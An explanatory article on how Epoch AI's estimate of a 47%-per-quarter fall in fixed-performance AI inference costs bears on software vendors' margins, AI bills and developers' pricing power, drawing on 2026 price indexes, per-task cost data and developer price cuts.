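# How the 47%-per-quarter fall in AI costs measured by Epoch AI affects the software market

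## What Epoch AI measured and what TechSpot concluded from it

In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of running AI models at a fixed level of performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year (Roodman, 2026, *The plunging price of thought*). Based on this estimate, TechSpot's October 1 article *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) argued that a decline at this pace could reshape the software market.

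Epoch AI measured what it costs to answer test questions. TechSpot's conclusion about the software industry also depends on several assumptions about how companies buy AI and who keeps the savings.

### Who pays whom, and for what

An AI model costs money at two stages. Training is a large expense that comes before any sales. Inference, which means running the trained model to produce an answer, uses computing power each time. Epoch's figures cover what users pay for inference.

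AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models and sell access to them. They usually charge business customers by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word memo is roughly 1,000 tokens. Customers pay for both the text they send and the text they receive. With "reasoning" models, they also pay for the pages of intermediate working that the model generates before its final answer.

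Many vendors of software such as payroll systems or design tools now build features on models they buy from AI developers, so the developers' prices become part of the vendors' costs. The vendors' customers have traditionally paid by the seat, which means a flat monthly or yearly fee for each named user.

That arrangement puts pressure on gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the product. Suppose a vendor charges $30 a month for a seat and spends $6 of it on hosting and support, for a gross margin of 80%. If it adds an AI assistant that costs another $6 per user in inference, without raising the price, the margin drops to 60%. If the inference bill then falls 13-fold, to 46 cents, the margin rises to 78%. This explains why software vendors care about a statistic based on exam questions, though the example optimistically assumes that users ask no more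 of the assistant than before, that last year's quality still satisfies them, and that no competitor forces the seat price down.

### How Epoch AI measured the fall

AI prices are hard to compare over time because the models keep changing. A 2026 model may cost the same per token as a 2024 model but be far more capable, and a price list would not show that improvement. Epoch therefore compares the prices of different models at the same level of performance.

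Epoch AI used benchmarks, which are standard tests that give AI models a fixed set of questions or tasks and score the results by a set rule. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), Epoch's summary of its report, describes the procedure. The researchers took five benchmarks covering mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. For a chosen score on a benchmark, they worked out the cheapest way to reach it at different dates over the last three years. The result is a fixed-performance cost, the lowest price at a given date for work of a set standard.

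The cost of answering a question depends on the price of each token and the number of tokens the model uses to reach its answer. A fall in either lowers the fixed-performance cost. TechSpot likewise notes that a newer model may need fewer tokens or less computing power for the same task, and that providers may cut prices as they install more efficient systems.

The series always follows the cheapest model that passes, so it reflects the prices available to a customer who is willing to switch. A vendor that keeps its product on one model pays less only when the developer cuts that model's price. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that prices fell only about 10% a year when measured with statistical agencies' methods, which follow the same model from month to month.

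The yearly figure follows from compounding. A 47% fall leaves 53% of the cost, and after four quarters the remainder is

0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 ≈ 0.079

or about 8% of the starting cost. One divided by 0.079 is 12.7, which Epoch rounds to 13. At that rate the cost halves every three months or so. A company paying $100,000 a year for a given volume of AI work would pay about $7,900 for the same work a year later and about $620 the year after that.

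### Old abilities and new ones

The 47% is an average of figures that vary considerably. The table lists the rates Roodman and Bye report, and the last column shows how each would change a $100 bill.

| | Fall per quarter | Fall per year | Left of $100 after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 47% | 13-fold | $8 |
| Game-based puzzles | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold | $11–14 |
| Mathematics problems | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold | $5–6 |
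| A performance level when it is new | 66% | 75-fold | $1 |
| The same level two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold | $21 |

The rate at which costs fall depends much more on how long ago a model first reached a given level of performance than on whether the task is mathematics or puzzles. When a model first reaches a level, the cost of that performance falls 66% in a quarter. Two years later, the quarterly fall is about half that. A possible explanation, according to Roodman and Bye, is that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, but competition and better technology soon remove most of it, so later price falls are smaller.

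This slowing reflects the age of an ability, not a slowdown in AI as a whole. New performance levels keep appearing, and the cost of each one falls steeply at first. Because the rate changes with age, the 13-fold average will fit few software products exactly. Many AI features, such as summarizing a document or sorting support tickets, use abilities that models have had for years. For those features the slower rate is probably the better guide, although the bills may already be small. A product that depends on something models learned to do last quarter starts from a much higher price and can expect a much faster fall. A vendor that always moves to the newest and best model buys a different level of performance each time, so the cost of a fixed level doesn't describe its bill.

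### The 30-cent question

Epoch's leading example comes from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam with PhD-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. According to Roodman and Bye, an OpenAI model released on January 31, 2025 could score 75% on it at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. Roodman and Bye report a 725-fold drop, though the rounded prices give 750.

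The 725-fold fall in eighteen months is real, but it is unusually steep and exaggerates the overall trend. At the average rate of 47% a quarter, costs would fall about 45-fold in that time. A 725-fold fall averages roughly 67% a quarter over the whole period, which is the pace Epoch found for brand-new performance levels.

Part of the steepness may come from one pricing decision. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on July 30, 2026. That is one day short of 18 months after January 31, 2025, so Epoch's end date appears to be the date of the price cut, even though Roodman and Bye describe it as the model's release date. If so, the cut alone accounts for a factor of five, and at Luna's earlier price the drop would have been about 145-fold. OpenAI attributed the cut to engineering work in which it used GPT-5.6 Sol, another model in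 the same family, to balance the load across its machines and remove wasted steps from the computation that produces answers.

Roodman and Bye call the first model o3, and TechSpot, following them, calls it "GPT o3". But the model that OpenAI made generally available on January 31, 2025 was o3-mini, as TechTarget's *OpenAI o3 explained* records, a scaled-down version that was less capable but needed less computing power. The full o3 did not become generally available until April of that year. The score also suggests that the model was o3-mini. OpenAI reported that o3-mini at its medium reasoning setting matched o1, an earlier model that scored about 78% on GPQA Diamond, while it had announced nearly 88% for the full o3.

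It is harder to tell whether the 30 cents is also o3-mini's cost, because Roodman and Bye do not break the figure down. If it is, only the label is wrong, and the example compares two small, economical models. If it is the full o3's cost, the starting point is too high and the 725-fold drop is overstated. Either way, the average for the five benchmarks should change little, since it does not depend on a single pair of models.

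### How much weight the estimate can bear

Roodman and Bye warn that the benchmarks behind Epoch's figures are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market and for how that cost compares with the price of other technologies. They consider the figures reasonably representative but ask readers not to treat them as exact.

The warning about benchmarks matters to software companies because two models with the same GPQA Diamond score may not be equally good at reading invoices or fixing a billing system. A small, cheap model may well match an older, larger one on a well-known exam but do worse on messier work. A vendor that wants the savings has to test whether the cheaper model holds up in its own product, and that testing also costs money. The measure also excludes retries and the time someone spends checking the output before a customer sees it.

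The evidence is also less detailed for earlier years. The five-benchmark analysis covers the period since 2023. Roodman and Bye write of a 13-fold yearly decline over the past five years, based on what they call coarser evidence going back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3. Three years of fairly detailed data and two of rougher evidence is a short record for any trend, especially one that companies might want to project forward.

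Epoch AI had previously estimated from prices per token that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. For matching GPT-4's performance on a set of PhD-level science questions, the figure was 40-fold. The fastest declines were the most recent, and Epoch said at the time that it was less clear those would last. Price per token ignores how many tokens a model uses, so it understates the cost of models that are cheap per token but use many of them. The newer method counts the whole cost of answering a question, which is some reason to trust it more. It finds a slower average decline, near the bottom of the earlier range.

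Most of the press coverage focused on Epoch's comparison of AI with other technologies. Epoch estimates that AI has become cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing, six times faster than computing power, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity. These multiples appear to compare rates of compound decline. TechSpot reports that battery costs fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024. At that pace, a 13-fold fall takes about 18 years, compared with one year for AI. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, lists the periods compared: 2021 to 2026 for AI, 2001 to 2022 for DNA sequencing, 1940 to 2001 for computing and 1892 to 1973 for electricity. The comparison therefore sets five years near the start of AI's commercial life against decades of the other technologies. The ranking matters little to the argument about software, because cheaper AI changes a vendor's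 costs by the same amount however fast other technologies got cheaper.

### TechSpot's argument

TechSpot sets out its case in a short summary at the top of the article. Taken apart, it runs as follows:

1. The cost of a fixed level of AI performance is collapsing, by nearly half every quarter.
2. More capable models could therefore become affordable for everyday use by the companies that build or buy AI systems.
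3. AI developers could find it harder to hold on to pricing power, which is the ability to keep a price above cost without losing most customers to rivals.
4. The software market could therefore take a new shape.

Only the statement about cost comes from Epoch's data. The rest is TechSpot's inference, hedged throughout with "could." Roodman and Bye, writing for Epoch, end by leaving open both whether the trend will continue and what it means for the industry.

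The most direct inference is that AI becomes affordable for everyday use. A vendor might want to run a model over a million customer messages, each about as demanding as a GPQA Diamond question. At 30 cents per message, the job would cost $300,000 and hardly anyone would do it, but at $0.0004 it would cost $400. This calculation doesn't account for whether companies will stay content with the older level of performance once a better one is on sale.

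The claim about pricing power needs more support. Epoch tracked what users pay, and its data do not show why prices fell. Rivals may be forcing developers to give up profit, or investors may be covering losses. Developers' own costs may also be falling just as quickly as prices, which would leave their profit unchanged. The 66% fall in the first quarters is consistent with developers having pricing power over a new ability and soon losing it, but Epoch suggested this explanation without measuring it.

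Other readers of the same report disagreed on this point. A day before TechSpot's article, the technology site Tom's Hardware published *The price of AI is crashing* (Martindale, 2026), with a subheading about the limited appeal of vendor loyalty and subscriptions when prices fall so fast. By contrast, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argued in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the decline is one reason why open models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run, threaten the leading developers less than they seem to. He pointed out that those developers' models are getting better and also cheaper to run at any given level of performance. On his reading, the leading companies bring about the falling price and can use it to defend their position.

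It is also unclear how much software the conclusion covers. The headline has "entire software market", while the article's first sentence has "advanced software market", which it doesn't define there. If "advanced" means products that rely heavily on an AI model, inference is a major cost and a 13-fold fall in its price will matter. The entire market also includes accounting packages, databases and booking systems, whose AI bills may be close to nothing. Cheap inference could still disrupt those businesses, for instance by making rival products easier to build, but not through their own costs.

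TechSpot's article includes caveats that its headline omits. It notes that Epoch did not measure the average price of every AI product or task. It also urges caution about the historical comparisons, because the AI figures before 2023 are estimates and the computing and electricity series ended decades ago. Costs fell steadily on some benchmarks, it reports, but on others they barely changed for long periods and then dropped suddenly. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, costs changed little between 2025 and 2026 before falling sharply in the middle of 2026. TechSpot concludes that no single cost curve applies to every kind of reasoning. A vendor whose product relied on mathematics of that difficulty, and whose 2025 budget assumed savings of 47% a quarter, would have gone over budget for several quarters before the price fell.

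## Price per answer, price per token, cost per task and the total bill

A vendor can go over budget even when AI prices fall as expected. Epoch's figures measure the cost of reaching a fixed test score, but the vendor's AI bill also depends on which models it picks, how much it uses them for and how many people use the product.

People discussing the price of AI may mean any of four things. One is the fixed-performance cost that Epoch tracked. The average price per token is total spending divided by total tokens, whichever models produced them. Cost per task covers everything a customer spends on AI to finish one piece of work, including long reasoning and failed attempts. The total bill adds up all the tasks:

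total bill = number of tasks × tokens per task × average price per token

Suppose a vendor's support assistant uses 100,000 tokens to read a ticket and draft a reply. At $10 per million tokens, that costs $1. A year later, the price per token has dropped 90%, and the vendor has replaced the assistant with an agent, a system in which the model works through many steps by itself. The agent looks up the customer's account, tries several fixes and tests each one, using 50 times as many tokens.

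| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average price per million tokens | $10 | $1 |
| Cost of the old, simple reply | $1 | $0.10 |
| Tokens used per ticket | 100,000 | 5 million |
| Cost per ticket as the vendor now handles it | $1 | $5 |
| Monthly bill for 1,000 tickets | $1,000 | $5,000 |

The old reply now costs a tenth of what it did, but the vendor pays five times as much per ticket. If customers like the agent enough to send it three times as many tickets, the monthly bill rises 15-fold. Conversely, a model with a higher price per token can make a task cheaper if it needs few enough tokens.

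### The same standard gets cheaper while the best gets more expensive

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), an MIT paper first posted in November 2025, estimates the fixed-performance cost from a different set of data. It uses token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, taken from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and tracks their prices. The researchers always used the cheapest provider's price and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model had used on a benchmark to get the cost of running the whole test. Their largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. The smallest, for SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real faults in software projects, has 21 prices for 19 models.

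To separate the passage of time from differences in quality, they fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(cost of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × log(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ × t

Here s is the model's score, as a share of the maximum, and t is the date. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in cost among models with the same score. In the main analysis, the researchers dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, because a cost-conscious buyer would have no reason to choose it.

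Costs fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems, which Gundlach and colleagues summarize as roughly 5- to 10-fold. That is 33% to 44% a quarter, somewhat below Epoch's 47%. The estimates are uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval for GPQA Diamond of 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold. The least certain estimate is for SWE-bench Verified, which of the three tests comes closest to what a software company would pay for. Its central estimate is a 4.7-fold fall, but the interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a price rise of nearly half.

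To work out why costs fell, Gundlach and colleagues also looked separately at open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. They reasoned that because many companies can offer the same open-weight model, its price should stay close to the cost of running it. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware of a given performance got about 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4. The remaining factor of 3.2 is their estimate of progress in algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and more efficient model designs.

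The cost for all models fell 1.15 times as fast as the cost for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, and about 2.5 times as fast on the mathematics problems. Gundlach and colleagues attribute differences of this kind to competition reducing developers' profit margins. The two ratios are too far apart to establish how much of the fall in cost came from lower profits.

Developers can also make each answer cheaper by spending more on training, for instance by training a small model for longer than usual or teaching it with a larger model's output. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a rough estimate that cutting the computing needed for each answer to a tenth takes 10 to 100 times as much computing in training. Higher training costs for the AI developer therefore offset part of the fall in inference prices.

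By contrast, running whichever model held the record on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, because record-holders were larger and produced longer reasoning. This can happen even as prices fall. In their example, inference gets 10 times cheaper but the next small improvement takes 100 times as much of it, so matching the record costs 10 times more. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond accompanied higher spending per run, so scores improved about half as fast at constant cost.

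### What businesses paid per token in 2026

Two indexes track the average price customers pay per token. Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, calculates one from what businesses on its platform spend on OpenAI and Anthropic models. Silicon Data, a market-data firm, weights prices by volume across a wider range of models, so its index also falls when customers switch to cheaper models. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, Axios, October 22, 2026) reports that Ramp's index had fallen 48% from a peak of $1.22 per million tokens in late February, and Silicon Data's had fallen 54%, from $2.07 in late May to just under $1.

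These are large declines, but slower than Epoch's rate implies. Between Ramp's peak and the Axios article lie about eight months, or 8/3 quarters. At 47% a quarter, the fall over that time would be

1 − 0.53^(8/3) ≈ 0.82

or 82%, which would have taken $1.22 down to about 22 cents. The actual figure was about 63 cents. For Silicon Data's index, five months at Epoch's rate would give a fall of about 65%. Both comparisons start from a peak, which makes the indexes look as if they fall faster than they usually do.

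Most of the gap probably reflects the quality of the models businesses were buying. An average price covers whatever models customers use that month, and new ones kept arriving. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that the average price paid for Anthropic's models spiked when the company launched Fable 5 in March, as did the average for OpenAI's models when it launched Sol in July. Both spikes later faded. According to Ramp's guide for businesses, its customers paid 7 cents per million tokens for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano in April 2026 and $1.00 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A company that moved half its work from GPT-5-nano to Opus 4.6 would have seen its average price rise from 7 cents to about 54 cents without any change in list prices.

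By late summer many businesses were switching to cheaper models, which seems to count against this explanation. According to Roytburg, frontier models, the most capable ones on sale, fell from about 53% of usage in early August to 45% by September. But the cheaper models were improving too. A customer who stepped down from the top model in September was probably still using a better model than February's best, and paying more than a model as good as February's best would by then have cost. Using fewer tokens per answer also lowers Epoch's measure without lowering the price per token.

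Agents, by contrast, lower the average price per token. During a long session, an agent repeatedly sends the model the same background material, which the provider stores and charges a reduced rate to reuse. Chris Clark of OpenRouter, a platform that connects software developers to many AI models, told Phillips that these cheap stored tokens had contributed to the fall. A customer's average price can therefore drop while list prices stay the same and its total bill rises.

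Fortune and Axios give different peaks for the Ramp index. Roytburg's article, from September 9, gives a peak of $1.15 in March and a fall of 41% to 68 cents, while Phillips gives a peak of $1.22 in late February. Neither explains the difference. Ramp may have revised its data between the two articles, or one figure may average over a longer period, which would make the peak lower and later. The difference has little effect on the size of the decline, which is 44% if measured from $1.22 to the September price of 68 cents. Ramp's guide is harder to reconcile with these figures because it gives an average of only 72 cents for April. Either the price dropped steeply within weeks of the peak or the guide covers a different mix of models.

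### What a finished task costs

Cost per task combines the price of tokens with how many a model uses per task. Artificial Analysis calculates it for its Intelligence Index, which averages results from a range of tests, many of them long tasks resembling office or research work.

Token prices can understate or overstate the difference in what two models cost per task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an example of overstatement. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on September 9 that Astra's tokens cost $10 per million for input and $50 for output, 2.5 times as much as those of GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest effort setting, however, a task cost only about 60% more, because Astra used fewer tokens. On a separate set of programming tasks, Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol and cost only about 15% more.

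Three weeks later, a cheaper OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, replaced GPT-6 Sol. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), the new model generated 10% to 30% more output at the same output price, but its cost per task fell 31%, from $1.05 to $0.72. Spending on output must have risen, so the saving must have come from input. OpenAI had increased the discount for reusing stored text from 90% to 95%, and the model may also have needed less input.

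In a November 17 comparison, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 on the index at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The cost per task for the same overall score therefore fell 85% in ten weeks, faster than the 66% a quarter that Epoch found for newly reached performance levels. List prices could account for the whole fall. Sol's tokens cost a fifth as much as Astra's, and a tenth as much when the model reuses stored text, so a mix of the two could easily come to 15%.

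This comparison is weak evidence of a trend because it covers only two models, both from the same company. But it does show how much a customer can lose by not switching models. A vendor that built its product on Astra in September and kept using it would have been paying more than six times the going rate by late November.

The cost of the best performance hasn't always risen in 2026. Artificial Analysis reported that when Astra was released, it tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for the top score at $3.26 a task, against $7.63 for Fable. Fable generated nearly three times as much output to reach that score. *The Price of Progress* found that record performance gets more expensive, but its data end in November 2025, and the finding describes that period better than it predicts any given release.

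Cost per task also depends on the tasks being measured, so figures from different dates may not be comparable. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page, which uses a newer version of the index with harder tests, gives $6.24 a task for the model that cost $3.26 in September, although the list price had not changed. A vendor's cost per task rises in a similar way when its customers gradually bring it harder problems. The effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons, makes a difference of the same order. In September, Astra cost $0.82 a task at its lowest setting and four times that at its highest.

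In JPMorgan's *Sector spotlight*, Candy and Harrison (2026) plotted token prices, tokens per task and cost per task on one chart, from early 2023 to mid-2026. They conclude that growth in tokens per task has offset part of the fall in prices, as customers moved from chatbots to research, programming and agents. However, they say in a footnote that their figures for tokens per task rest on "illustrative assumptions" about those types of work. Since they calculated cost per task by multiplying the other two, the chart explains well how the offset works but can't be used to measure its size.

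### Whether new abilities stay expensive

If each new ability takes more tokens than the last, a vendor that wants to keep up may never see its costs fall. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued this in *How Well Does RL Scale?* in October 2025. He examines reinforcement learning, the training developers use to turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model. In this training, the model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers.

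Ord argues that most of the improvement comes from letting the model think for longer. In one of his examples, a reasoning model used about 30 times as many tokens as the model it was based on, and the extra tokens raised its score much more than the training alone did. A developer pays for training once and can spread the expense over all its customers, but the longer reasoning costs money every time the model is used.

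Ord then asks whether more training could replace longer answers. Using charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1, he estimates that 100 times as much inference raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would have to grow 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in inference. Developers could afford the first increases because they started with so little reinforcement learning. Once it makes up half of all training, another 10-fold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. A later version of the essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, concludes that most further gains from reinforcement learning will require many times more reasoning tokens, and so higher costs for whoever runs the model.

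In December 2025, Ord applied the idea to agents in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He used data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long a human expert would need for them. He divided the cost of running a model by those human hours to get an hourly rate. OpenAI's GPT-5 came to about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as a human software engineer. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising, but warns that he had few models to work with and that the prices for some OpenAI models were estimates based on the older o1. His method may also overstate the rate, because the budget a model needs to reach its longest time horizon has to cover the hardest tasks it ever completes, but he divides that budget by the length of a task it completes only half the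 time.

In February 2026, Epoch AI published *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply to Ord by its researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain. Denain accepts that harder tasks often need more steps and that somebody must pay for them at every use, but argues that the expense doesn't last. Ord looked at models that were the best available when they came out, which leaves out how much cheaper the same ability becomes afterwards. Denain estimates that its cost falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

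He gives an example from FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Each token cost nearly three times as much, but the cost of reaching that score still fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Denain also doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because Ord read it from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and better training methods could change the relationship.

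Ord describes the price of an ability on the day it arrives and Denain describes the price a year or two later, so their arguments conflict less than they first appear to. If a new ability takes 30 times as much inference as the old one, its cost would fall to the old level in 18 to 25 months at Denain's rates, or in about 16 months at Epoch's later average of 13-fold a year. A vendor whose customers will wait that long can plan on cheap AI. If its rivals launch the feature on the first day, it will have to pay the early price or lose sales, and a newer feature will have arrived by the time that one is cheap.

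Denain gives two reasons to be cautious about his own position. Very small models may lack general ability however well developers train them. Small models trained on the output of larger ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so part of the measured fall in cost may not hold outside benchmarks.

### Finished and checked work

Customers usually pay for finished work, which takes more than a model's answer. Suppose the AI for a task costs $6.24, the November figure for GPT-6 Astra, and an employee who earns $60 an hour spends 15 minutes checking the result. The total is $21.24. If the vendor switches to a model that costs 15% as much, the AI cost drops to 94 cents and the total to $15.94. An 85% fall in the AI cost therefore cuts the total by 25%, and even free AI would leave a cost of $15. Larger savings would require models reliable enough to need less checking.

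Longer tasks fail more often, and the customer pays for the failed attempts. *Agent economics*, a rough calculation that builds on Ord's work, assumes that an agent's chance of success halves with each additional stretch of work of a certain length. A 10-hour task then costs much more than twice as much per success as a 5-hour one, while the cost of human labor only doubles. If the chance halves every hour, a 13-fold price cut would extend the longest task worth giving to an agent by less than four hours, because four more hours would require 16 times as many attempts on average. Doubling the agent's reliability, so that the chance halves every two hours, would double the length of the longest worthwhile task. A steady failure rate is a strong assumption, however. If agents that get through the early steps fail less often later on, retrying stays affordable for longer tasks.

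Benchmark scores don't measure how much checking a model's work will need. In November 2026, Epoch AI (2026) tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Sol, which matched GPT-6 Astra at a much lower cost, scored three points lower than its predecessor on programming tasks. Artificial Analysis traced most of the drop to questions about existing code, where the new model was more likely to leave out important facts. A vendor that used Sol in a programming assistant would have to decide whether the savings outweighed the extra time its customers spent finding the omissions.

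## Whether AI developers can hold their prices

When a software vendor can switch to a cheaper AI model, the developer of the original model has less room to charge above its costs. TechSpot argues that AI developers could lose pricing power this way. Falling prices alone don't show this, because the developers' costs are falling too.

Suppose a developer sells a million tokens for $10 and spends $4 producing them, a gross margin of 60%. A more efficient model then cuts the cost to $2, and the developer lowers its price to $5. The margin is still 60%, but the developer now earns $3 per million tokens instead of $6, so it must sell twice as many to make the same profit. If instead a rival forces the price down to $5 while the cost stays at $4, the margin drops to 20%. Customers see the same price cut in both cases, but the developer has lost pricing power only in the second.

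### How long a lead lasts

A developer can charge a premium for a new ability only until another model matches it. The premium falls most when the matching model is open-weight, because such models sell at close to cost. The developer may also undercut its best model with a cheaper one of its own.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model and then a cheaper one, according to the timeline in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Three weeks later it released Opus 5.5, which Woolf considers better, at $4 and $20. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, also at $10 and $50, and GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29 at $2 and $10. Woolf found Sol's performance comparable to Astra's, partly from using it himself. If he is right about both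 models, the price per token of flagship-level work fell 60% at Anthropic and 80% at OpenAI in under four weeks.

A developer may undercut its own model because a rival would otherwise do so. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other on September 22. But selling two models lets a developer charge two prices. Customers who need the best model pay for it, and those who care more about cost buy the cheaper one instead of leaving. Anthropic held the price of its top model, charging the same input and output prices for Fable 5.1 as for Fable 5. But neither company could hold the price of a given level of performance once a cheaper model matched it.

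Revenue therefore depends on staying ahead of competitors. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with those of its rivals. Users disliked several versions of Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. The article also mentions claims that summer is a slow season. Because revenue still grew quickly, the slowdown is evidence of a weaker lead rather than of customers leaving in large numbers.

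*Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, reports that businesses often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new releases change which model is best. Ramp's price data fit this pattern: each company's average price rose after a launch and later fell. However, Roytburg's article in Fortune dates the launch of Fable 5 to March, while Woolf dates it to June. If Woolf is right, something else caused the spring rise in Anthropic's average price.

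### The price cuts of 2026

The table shows the main changes in Woolf's timeline, in dollars per million tokens. The last column is the reduced rate for reusing stored text.

| Date | Model | Input | Output | Stored input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 | $0.50 |
| June 26 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 | $6 | $0.10 |
| July 24 | Anthropic Opus 5 | $5 | $25 | $0.50 |
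| July 30 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna, after cut | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 |
| August 21 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol, after temporary cut | $4 | $20 | $0.40 |
| September 22 | OpenAI GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 |
| September 22 | Anthropic Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 |
| September 29 | OpenAI GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.10 |

In about three months, the list price fell by 90% or slightly more for a Luna model and by 60% to 80% for a Sol model, depending on the kind of token. Anthropic made smaller cuts, lowering Opus prices by 20% for new input and output and by 60% for stored input.

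The price of stored input matters most to customers who run agents. Woolf puts stored input at 96% to 99% of a coding agent's token spending, and estimates that Anthropic's 75% cut to this price for Fable 5.1 made the model 70% to 75% cheaper to use. The saving is smaller if his percentages are shares of the number of tokens rather than of their cost. With 97% stored input, 2% new input and 1% output, the average price would have fallen from $1.67 to $0.94 per million tokens, or 44%.

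Before the cuts began, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported on June 11 that OpenAI was considering lower prices because it expected Anthropic to reduce its own. Woolf sees the later cuts as tit-for-tat, but he doubts that this rivalry alone explains an 80% cut to Luna. He points to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which released V4 Flash in April, an open-weight model priced at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output. OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task implied that Luna at its old price would have lost to another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro. In August, Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) also described American developers as cutting prices to keep customers who were turning to DeepSeek and its Chinese competitor Moonshot.

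Cost savings made some of these cuts possible. OpenAI credited engineering work for Luna's lower price, and Anthropic said Opus 5.5's price reflects its need for less computing power than Opus 5. A company with no close rivals would have had less reason to pass on so much of the savings. Efficiency and competition probably both contributed, but how much each did can't be determined from list prices.

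### More sellers and easier switching

Many customers can switch models with little work. Woolf notes that a programmer can do so by changing a setting in a coding tool or the model's name in a request sent through OpenRouter. He found the leading models hard to tell apart except by subjective impression. Google and Meta sell models that could replace OpenAI's or Anthropic's for some work, and Meta has added a low-cost one, Muse Ember.

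A third large American seller is also gaining business customers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 6.3% of the businesses on Ramp's platform paid SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, in October, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. In October, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, expects competition among the three to put more pressure on prices. These percentages include every business that pays a company any amount, so a firm trying Grok on one small project counts as much as one that has moved all its work to Grok.

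Large buyers have more influence over prices than these counts suggest. On Ramp's platform, 1% of businesses account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn there. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. A buyer of that size can ask for a discount or threaten to leave. Customers may also leave when an AI developer starts competing with them. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered the same market with Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra.

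In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, called the risk to AI developers of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and said some open models were just as good. Sales figures from the following months show a milder effect.

### What customers still pay extra for

In early September, businesses on Ramp's platform paid an average of 90 cents per million tokens for Anthropic's models and 48 cents for OpenAI's. Kharazian told Roytburg that Anthropic had charged nearly double OpenAI's price all year and probably had some pricing power, but that its edge was "wearing down" as OpenAI's share of tokens grew.

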